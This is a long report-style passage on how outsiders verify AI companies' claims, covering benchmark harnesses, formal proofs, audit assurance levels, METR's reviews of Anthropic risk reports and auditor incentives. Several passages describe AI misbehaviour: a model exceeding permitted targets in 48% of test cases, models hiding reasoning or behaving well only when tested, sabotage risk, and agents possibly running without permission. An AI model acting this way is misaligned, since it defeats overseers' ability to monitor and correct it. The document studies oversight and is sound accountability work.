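| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra therefore had twelve scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, ranging from 17.5% to 99.9%. On the model's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". This is the highest of the twelve scores, and OpenAI didn't name the setup behind it in that sentence.

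OpenAI has a reasonable case for the adapted setup. It argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness understated what its models could do. Turning on retained reasoning and condensed conversations had tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A customer whose software uses these features will get performance closer to the higher score.

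ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because ARC Prize believes a truly general AI should manage without special help. It now reports both scores with clear labels, which seems right, since each is accurate for a different question. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far, because no harness can solve a puzzle without a capable model. A perfect score also doesn't rule out faults in everyday use. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported users' complaints about faults in the same week as the 100% score.

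Readers could compare the two setups only because ARC Prize ran both and published the results. The GPT-6 Astra launch page also includes a safety result that is harder to check. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards customers normally get, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. To repeat the comparison, an outsider would need OpenAI's test and a copy of Sol without those safeguards.

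### Proofs that don't depend on trust

Readers can check a mathematical proof without knowing who wrote it or how, unlike most of what AI companies publish. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also corrected 14 manuscripts within 24 hours, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026).

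About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. None of the three withdrawn papers included Lean code, as one would expect if Lean's checks catch errors such as a wrong sign.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a particular statement, but people still have to confirm that this is the statement they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but accidentally allows the numbers to be zero, which makes it false. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempt to prove it. The greater danger is a statement that is true and proved but weaker than the paper's claim.

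For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. It described the code as formalising "many of the proofs" and promised to add more. Still, a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem. Xena saw no reason to expect the other checks to fail, but noted that in many cases nobody had yet carried them out systematically.

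Checking a claim can also require a more powerful computer than the outside reader has. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the blog's author to look at the 13 million lines of code. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the author declined to vouch for the work until the code had compiled. Anthropic then lent the author access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. The company's help doesn't weaken the result much, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

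Where no formal proof exists, experts have to read the argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented the company's attempts at ten research problems. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company said after feedback from specialists that at least five were probably correct, while one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. Specialists were still reviewing several others. Checking a formal proof in Lean would have been faster, but both methods let outsiders show that the company is wrong.

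### How many problems did the model fail to solve?

A correct proof doesn't show how hard it was to get. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noticed that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, a success rate of 2%. That is hearsay, but the ten proofs can't be used to check it, because they could all be correct however many problems OpenAI had tried.

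OpenAI disclosed more in October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It said it had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, and it published statistics on attempted problems, estimates of computing time and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Mowshowitz put the number of problems at about 4,000. Results on 372 of them would mean the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. That rate is much more informative than a list of successes, although readers still have to take the 4,000 on trust.

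The same applies to how OpenAI obtained the results. The company said that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If so, the model needed very little help. But a proof that a researcher had steered through twenty rounds of hints would look the same on the page, and Lean would also accept it. Outsiders couldn't try the prompts either, because the model was unreleased (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

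A valid proof also doesn't settle who deserves credit for the ideas. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that mathematicians complained in August that OpenAI wasn't following their field's academic standards. The company replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results, met the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Experts can judge complaints about missing citations by comparing the published papers, but they would need evidence from inside OpenAI to find out what the model drew on.

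### Who found the enzymes?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Its function was still unknown in early October. Other laboratories can confirm or refute the biological claim without having to trust Anthropic, by looking for the system in the DNA data, making the enzymes and finding out what they do.

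*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report (Hunt, 2026), covers a dispute over how the discovery happened. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

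Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. If both statements are true, the Copenhagen work couldn't have reached the agents by either of the most obvious routes. Coincidence is also plausible, because two groups that search similar data for similar patterns may well find the same thing.

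Mestre's team could use its dated conversations with Claude to prove what it had shared and when. But it would need Anthropic's training records and access logs to show whether anyone at the company, or any of its models, had used the material.

How much guidance staff gave the agents should be easier to establish. Staff who told the agents which viruses to search and what kind of pattern to look for would have contributed much more than staff who asked for anything interesting. The full record of 950 agents working for 21 hours covers about 20,000 agent-hours, far too much for a person to read, but the instructions might fill only a few pages. They could also be revealing, judging by the prompts from another Anthropic project. When the company used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography, Willison noted, its prompts included the reminder that "we are not looking for low hanging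 fruit". The word "again" at the start of that sentence suggests that a person wrote it after seeing results that weren't good enough.

### Where the outsiders had to stop

These cases, like the press investigations of games, can't show how often companies' claims are accurate, because retests that confirm a company's claim rarely make the news. Most of the cases also concern what a model can do, because companies advertise capabilities with numbers that outsiders can try to reproduce.

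How quickly a claim was checked depended largely on when the company let outsiders use the model. Epoch AI published its o3 result two days after the model's release, but almost four months after OpenAI had announced the higher score. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra before launch and published both the higher and lower scores on launch day. But access doesn't guarantee a prompt check, as the case of Epic's sepsis model showed.

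In every case, outsiders could check claims about the result but not claims about the process behind it. They couldn't establish whether OpenAI had trained on FrontierMath problems, how many prompts a theorem had taken, or who had directed the search for the enzymes.

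## What access does an audit of an AI developer need?

Only someone who can read OpenAI's training records could find out whether the company trained a model on FrontierMath problems. Companies are unlikely to publish these records, some of which competitors or attackers could misuse. Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by reading a company's confidential records and publishing only a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose the same arrangement for the leading AI companies.

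In a third-party audit, an outside body uses non-public information to verify whether a stated standard has been met. AI companies already give outsiders some non-public access, ranging from two weeks with an unreleased model to a desk in the company's office.

### Why access to one model isn't enough

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an accurate audit of a model could still mislead the public about the company that made it. The auditor may examine the best-known model while a riskier one runs inside the company. The company may change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit, so that customers get a system nobody checked. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination, for example when a user splits a harmful project across several harmless-looking chats. A company with a well-defended public service may leave its training servers exposed. A thief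 who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the safeguards the auditor saw.

They therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. A company that can't account for all its chips may be training a model it hasn't mentioned. An auditor who knows who wrote a document, and what the writer stood to gain, can better judge how far to trust it.

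### Four levels of assurance

Few audits could cover all of that, so Brundage and colleagues assign each audit an AI Assurance Level (AAL) based on how much confidence it supports. The costs are the group's rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off; written statements; a few interviews | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
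| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models and their training data; detailed logs; internal messages about safety; any decision the auditor wants to examine | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
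| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of computing; buildings and staff at short notice | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding gives little information about the company's other systems and soon goes out of date. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, and could report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its own rules for releasing the model. An AAL-2 audit can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a sophisticated fraud.

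At AAL-3, auditors can inspect the whole company. They could state that it had carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size, but when the stakes are very high, someone who thinks the company would exploit any chance to cheat still shouldn't rely on that statement. At AAL-4, which assumes the company would cheat if it could, several independent teams would inspect the company, take apart samples of its hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The idea comes from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think countries might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

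For now, the paper recommends AAL-1 for developers of frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Its near-term goal is AAL-2 for the most advanced companies, such as any that built a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January 2026, its contributors expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they have an interest in the demand for audits.

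### One claim at each level

Suppose a company states that it ran a safety test on the final model before release, much as Anthropic does in its system cards. The company is claiming that the test took place, that it was run on the final version, and that it was done before the release date.

An AAL-1 auditor can run a similar test on the model and ask questions if the result is very different from the company's. But for the three facts, the auditor relies mainly on the company's written statement. If an employee tested an older snapshot by mistake and nobody noticed, the statement will probably contain the same mistake.

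At AAL-2 the auditor can ask for the test log, compare its date and model version with the release records, and rerun the test. But the auditor sees only samples. Suppose the company ran 200 tests and the auditor checks 20 at random. If staff used the wrong model version in 40 of the 200, the auditor has about a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If they used it in only one, the chance is 10%. Sampling is therefore likely to detect a widespread problem but miss an isolated one, even if it affected the most important test.

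AAL-3 auditors have the full logs and can follow important decisions as the company makes them. They could also learn facts the original statement left out, for example that the model failed the test twice before it passed. AAL-4 adds protection against forgery, because the hardware would record which model it ran and when.

### What METR found in Anthropic's records

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to material the public couldn't see. The reviews were less than full audits, partly because nobody has agreed on detailed criteria for an audit, but they give some idea of what such access reveals.

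The earliest review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. The review took about ten weeks, and Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report, an internal review and sample data from its alignment tests. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. It was less convinced by the claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning, since a model might follow a simple bad aim without writing it down. A draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic revised its report.

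METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. Several concerned Opus 4's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering, which people can monitor for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out. Anthropic at first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought, a claim METR could hardly have checked by testing the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

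METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview is weak evidence. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into training.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, took three weeks. The reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. They objected that the alignment tests might mean little if the model could tell it was being tested. They also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, since it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

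The withheld passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. The reviewers sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions and probably learned more from the answers. Anthropic told them that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks, although staff had done a basic check of those by hand. It also admitted that an experiment on covert sabotage had faults, and these had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable of sabotage than it was. Learning of the faults made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments.

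Anthropic's revised report removed two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and advises readers to use the review of the original, which shows what Anthropic wrote before outsiders commented.

### The missing answer

Anthropic relied on the same survey when it argued in another report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It reported that none of the 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that five of them had at first answered differently. It followed up with those five and said they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

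During the next review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) considered this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR had missed the error in its previous review, writing that all five had changed their answers. It found out only when it returned and learned more about the follow-up.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the updated version of that review, assumes that Anthropic will correct the count but still finds the survey weak. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the risk could have been considerable even if everyone had chosen it. Staff could also see from the survey's title that it was about a safety threshold, which may have nudged some of them towards a reassuring answer. METR accepted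 Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

### Closer access and a sharper disagreement

Jurkovic and colleagues relied on Anthropic's internal risk report alone for their October 2026 review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covered a different section and drew on extensive company data. The reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

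METR published an estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Anthropic said it made heavy redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

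Closer access may make reviewers tougher, but the models had also become much more capable since METR's first review, so the risk itself had changed.

In its early-2026 study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could also read the raw chains of thought of the companies' internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on a small scale without permission, but couldn't have made such an operation very hard to stop. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so the public can't tell whether one was in a worse position than the others. Participants could also leave silently, so readers don't know whether a fifth company dropped out.

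Most access is still much narrower. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had ten business days with the model, Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. This level of access is close to AAL-1, and the main evidence came from Anthropic.

### What a government tester can learn

A tester who sees only how a model behaves may not learn why it behaves that way. The British government's AI Security Institute had found that earlier Claude models were especially likely to refuse to help with AI safety research. When Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 did much better, METR replied that the improvement was weak evidence unless someone knew its cause. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR dropped the objection, but the public doesn't know what the explanation was.

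### What the industry accepts

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, supports outside assessment "where appropriate" as a complement to a company's internal work, not a replacement for it. Outsiders can confirm the company's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks, such as in biology. The forum says they should first show that they can keep secrets, and should receive "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and model weights.

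Some of this caution is reasonable. An auditor that holds the secrets of several AI companies is an attractive target, and METR (2026) has disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near-misses. Auditors can reduce the danger by working on the company's own computers, as METR's team at Anthropic does, or by splitting the work so that no one sees everything.

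Confidentiality also limits what auditors can say outside the audit. In its confidentiality policy, METR (2026) tells staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. They should avoid even saying that no company is close to being able to do a certain task, except in official communications. The policy protects the companies that opened their records, but also keeps some of the best-informed people out of public arguments about AI.

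The forum's "minimum information necessary" is harder to defend, because someone has to decide what is necessary before the auditor has looked. On a narrow view of what is necessary, Anthropic's first answer about its training would have been enough. The forum also suggests that a limited check may be enough for models far below a dangerous threshold. But how far below a model is is often in dispute, as it was between METR and Anthropic in November.

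Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw conclusions from a company's refusal to grant access. If the company has no good reason for refusing, the auditor should assume the worst, as buyers in Grossman's model do when a box of apples is unlabelled. A neutral party would have to decide what counts as a good reason, and AI auditing has no such party yet.

### The case for auditors on the payroll

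A company's internal auditors can avoid many of these difficulties because they already have access, know which records exist, can read sensitive records without creating a new security risk, and can examine a decision before the company acts on it. The Frontier Model Forum would accept assessments by insiders who are sufficiently independent of the teams whose work they examine.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with two reviews, an internal one by other Anthropic staff and an external one by METR. METR received a draft of the internal review while writing its own review. An outside reviewer can use such a document to learn what knowledgeable insiders are worried about.

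But internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries, and readers can't tell how freely they spoke. Brundage and colleagues consider them too close to the company to provide credible assurance on their own. Access to records also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them. Anthropic had all its training records when it gave METR the wrong impression about pressure on the chain of thought, and it checked more carefully only after an outsider asked.

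The two kinds of audit work best together. In the 200-test example, an internal team could check every log, and an outside auditor could recheck 20 to see whether the team had checked them properly. The auditor could also plant a few errors and count how many the team finds. METR recommended a similar exercise for Anthropic's monitoring and its scans of training tasks.

### What hashes and logs can prove

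Technical tools can replace some of the trust that audits require. One such tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash, and with a sound formula nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same hash. An auditor could record the hash of the weights that the company tested and later compare it with the hash of the weights it released. If the hashes match, the files are identical.

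A matching hash doesn't show that the company is using the hashed file to answer customers. It doesn't cover the filters, instructions and tools around the model unless the auditor hashes those too, and it doesn't show whether the test was any good. A mismatch may have a harmless cause, since compressing a model to cut running costs also changes its hash.

For AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing the models' behaviour instead, using what they call statistical signatures. Suppose an auditor asks the audited model and the one customers use the same question 1,000 times each. The audited model answers "yes" 70% of the time, and the customers' model 60%. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about two percentage points, so a gap of ten is strong evidence that the two systems differ. With many such questions, the check becomes quite sensitive. It could still miss a model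 that behaves differently only in rare situations, which may be the dangerous ones.

A replayable log contains everything needed to repeat a test: the model version, the questions, the settings, the answers and the scoring rules. An auditor can rescore the saved answers without running the model, which would expose arithmetic mistakes or lenient grading. Rerunning the test is less exact because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, models don't always give the same answer twice and outsiders often can't get a near-identical version of the model.

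A company can also chain the entries together by including in each one the hash of the entry before it. If it gives the latest hash to an outsider every day, it can't later delete or alter an old result, such as an embarrassing test, without breaking the chain. But auditors can't use the chain to find tests the company never logged, or to confirm that an entry was true when it was written. To look for missing tests, they would have to compare the logs with a full account of what the company's chips were doing, which is still difficult to produce.

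Other tools protect both the evaluator and the company. In a secure enclave, a sealed area of a chip, an evaluator can run secret questions on a company's secret model without either party seeing the other's material. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried such a system, though only with small models that the company doesn't use in its products. If the system worked on full-size models, companies could no longer train their models for the test, and they would lose one reason to refuse access.

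### Is the science good enough?

Even an audit with full access may not settle the most important questions. The Frontier Model Forum calls the science of evaluation "still nascent" and says that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. A model that recognises tests may behave well only while someone is testing it. METR says that much of the evidence it saw about the pace of Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain.

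This objection applies strongly to any audit that declares a model safe, but much less to claims about what the company did. Auditors don't need a better theory of AI to find out which version of a model a company tested, when it ran the test, or how many of 16 employees answered a question. METR's two clearest corrections were to Anthropic's accounts of its training and its survey. Both required METR to keep asking questions and Anthropic to be willing to check its records.

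Auditors can therefore do useful work now if they distinguish conclusions about a company's conduct from conclusions about its model's abilities. They can use records to check whether the company followed its release rules. But even with perfect records, they could wrongly conclude that the model cannot help with a cyberattack, because that conclusion depends on how well anyone can measure such abilities.

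The public may mistake an auditor's confirmation of a result for a finding about how the developer achieved it. An auditor of Volkswagen in 2014 could truthfully have confirmed that its diesel cars had passed the official laboratory test, but would have had to read the engine software to learn why they passed.

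## Does an auditor paid by the developer stay honest?

An auditor who has read every log can still write a lenient report, and has a reason to if the audited company chose and pays them. Most commercial auditors work on those terms. It is hard to tell how much this distorts their reports, because usually nobody knows what an honest report would have contained. Four economists measured the distortion in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the auditors were measuring pollution and someone else could repeat the measurements.

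### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, sampled waste water and boiler smoke, and sent its report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The written rules looked strict. Audit teams needed four people with relevant degrees, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

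Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and factories all told them before the study that the audits were unreliable. Factories also paid too little for thorough audits. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

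The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed such an audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 240 of them, nothing changed. For the other 233, chosen by lot, Duflo and colleagues and the regulator changed four things in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
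- Engineering colleges, which never competed for these audits, measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took new measurements at some of the plants under the old system. The auditors didn't know that this might happen.

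| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, then, auditors wrongly passed about 29% of all readings. The reform cut that by roughly 80%.

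For soot and dust, nearly three-quarters of the reports under the old system gave readings "just under the limit", meaning between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found few plants in that band and 59% over the limit, so the auditors had apparently made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. If factories had been saving money by cleaning their smoke only as much as the law requires, the colleges would have found many more plants in the band. The reform didn't end the false reporting completely, as the 39% shows.

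The same audit firms reported more honestly under the reform. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems, and when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's own reports, they found that firms reported more pollution at the reformed plants. The improvement therefore did not come simply from the reform attracting more honest firms.

The factories also responded to the reform by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

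The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. Honest reports made these plants clean up because they had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over.

### Which part of the reform worked?

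Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much each change contributed, though there is some weaker evidence on this.

The best of this evidence comes from paying auditors for accuracy, which began in the second year. Reported pollution at the reformed plants then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. The timing was not randomised, so something else could have changed at the same moment, but the jump interrupted a steady decline and is hard to explain otherwise.

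The repeat measurements may also have mattered by themselves. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised someone might check them there too. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

There is no separate evidence for random assignment and the central pool, only an argument. If factories can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency wins business even when someone checks some of the audits. If the fee is generous but nobody checks, an auditor can keep the extra money or share it with the factory. Even an auditor with no client to please will skip the sampling if the fee doesn't cover it. The argument is convincing, but it also implies that any one of these changes might achieve little alone.

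### Rating agencies and accountants

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and before the 2008 financial crisis the borrower or the bank selling the debt commonly paid for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies that suggest how this affected the ratings. In one, Griffin and Tang studied an agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans at the centre of the crisis. The agency's internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so some people at the agency could see the problem.

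Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the rated companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake, which is what a conflict of interest would produce.

The reform of financial auditing is a partial success, at least in changing the rules. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors of American public companies under the supervision of a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit, investigates bad work and sets fines. It also restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited. But those companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had argued for forcing companies to change auditors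 regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues don't measure whether company accounts became more accurate, so the act is better evidence that a government can impose supervision on auditors than that supervision is enough.

### Who chooses and pays the AI evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators in autumn 2026. Huo (2026) noted in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that questions "abound" about the field's independence. The obvious questions are the ones that arose in Gujarat.

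AI developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic picked METR, the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz considers all four good choices, but a company could pick more accommodating evaluators next year.

Developers pay some evaluators but not others. Anthropic pays Accenture (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), though it said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. METR was not paid for its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. In August 2026, METR said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That would cover more than a hundred audits at the most limited of the four AI Assurance Levels, so the money for evaluation needn't come from developers, although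 METR also has research to fund.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that one client's fee is unlikely to make it financially dependent. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but its embedded team can't work without the company's cooperation.

Donors can have interests too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, and argued that much of the field's funding comes from charities connected with effective altruism and the AI industry. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its donors worry about AI catastrophes. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) also reported attacks on evaluators over these ties. It isn't clear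 which way such money would push a report, because a donor who fears AI may welcome alarming findings, while one who owns part of an AI company may not.

### Editing, access and jobs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. In private, both companies sought significant control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Two days after the report, Anthropic announced terms under which it cannot veto what METR publishes but can require certain redactions.

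Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but as another source told Reuters, the information a company most wants to protect can also be what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. The negotiators also discussed barring evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time. This would protect secrets but make the evaluators more dependent on a single company's goodwill.

A developer can influence an auditor's report without editing it, by limiting whom the auditor can talk to and what it can read. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one of OpenAI's assessors, Apollo Research, can speak freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said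 none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

These limits matter most for facts an assessor wouldn't know to ask about. For example, an employee who wants to mention a skipped test must accept that the employer will hear about the conversation.

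Evaluators also know that they may want access again, and a company can give them less next time without making it obvious. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes researchers who share one connection to an unreleased model and soon reach its usage cap. A company could greatly weaken an evaluation by leaving such a cap in place, and nobody could prove that it did so as punishment.

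The forum has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard can't deal with this threat of lost access, and criticises its employment check for missing people who recently worked for the developer, used to consult for it, or have a pending job offer from it.

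Job offers may tempt auditors more than fees do. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AI companies often lure away the few people qualified to audit them. People also move in the other direction. The head of the evaluation group Guidelight used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and Miles Brundage, the first author of the proposal for AI Assurance Levels, spent seven years at OpenAI.

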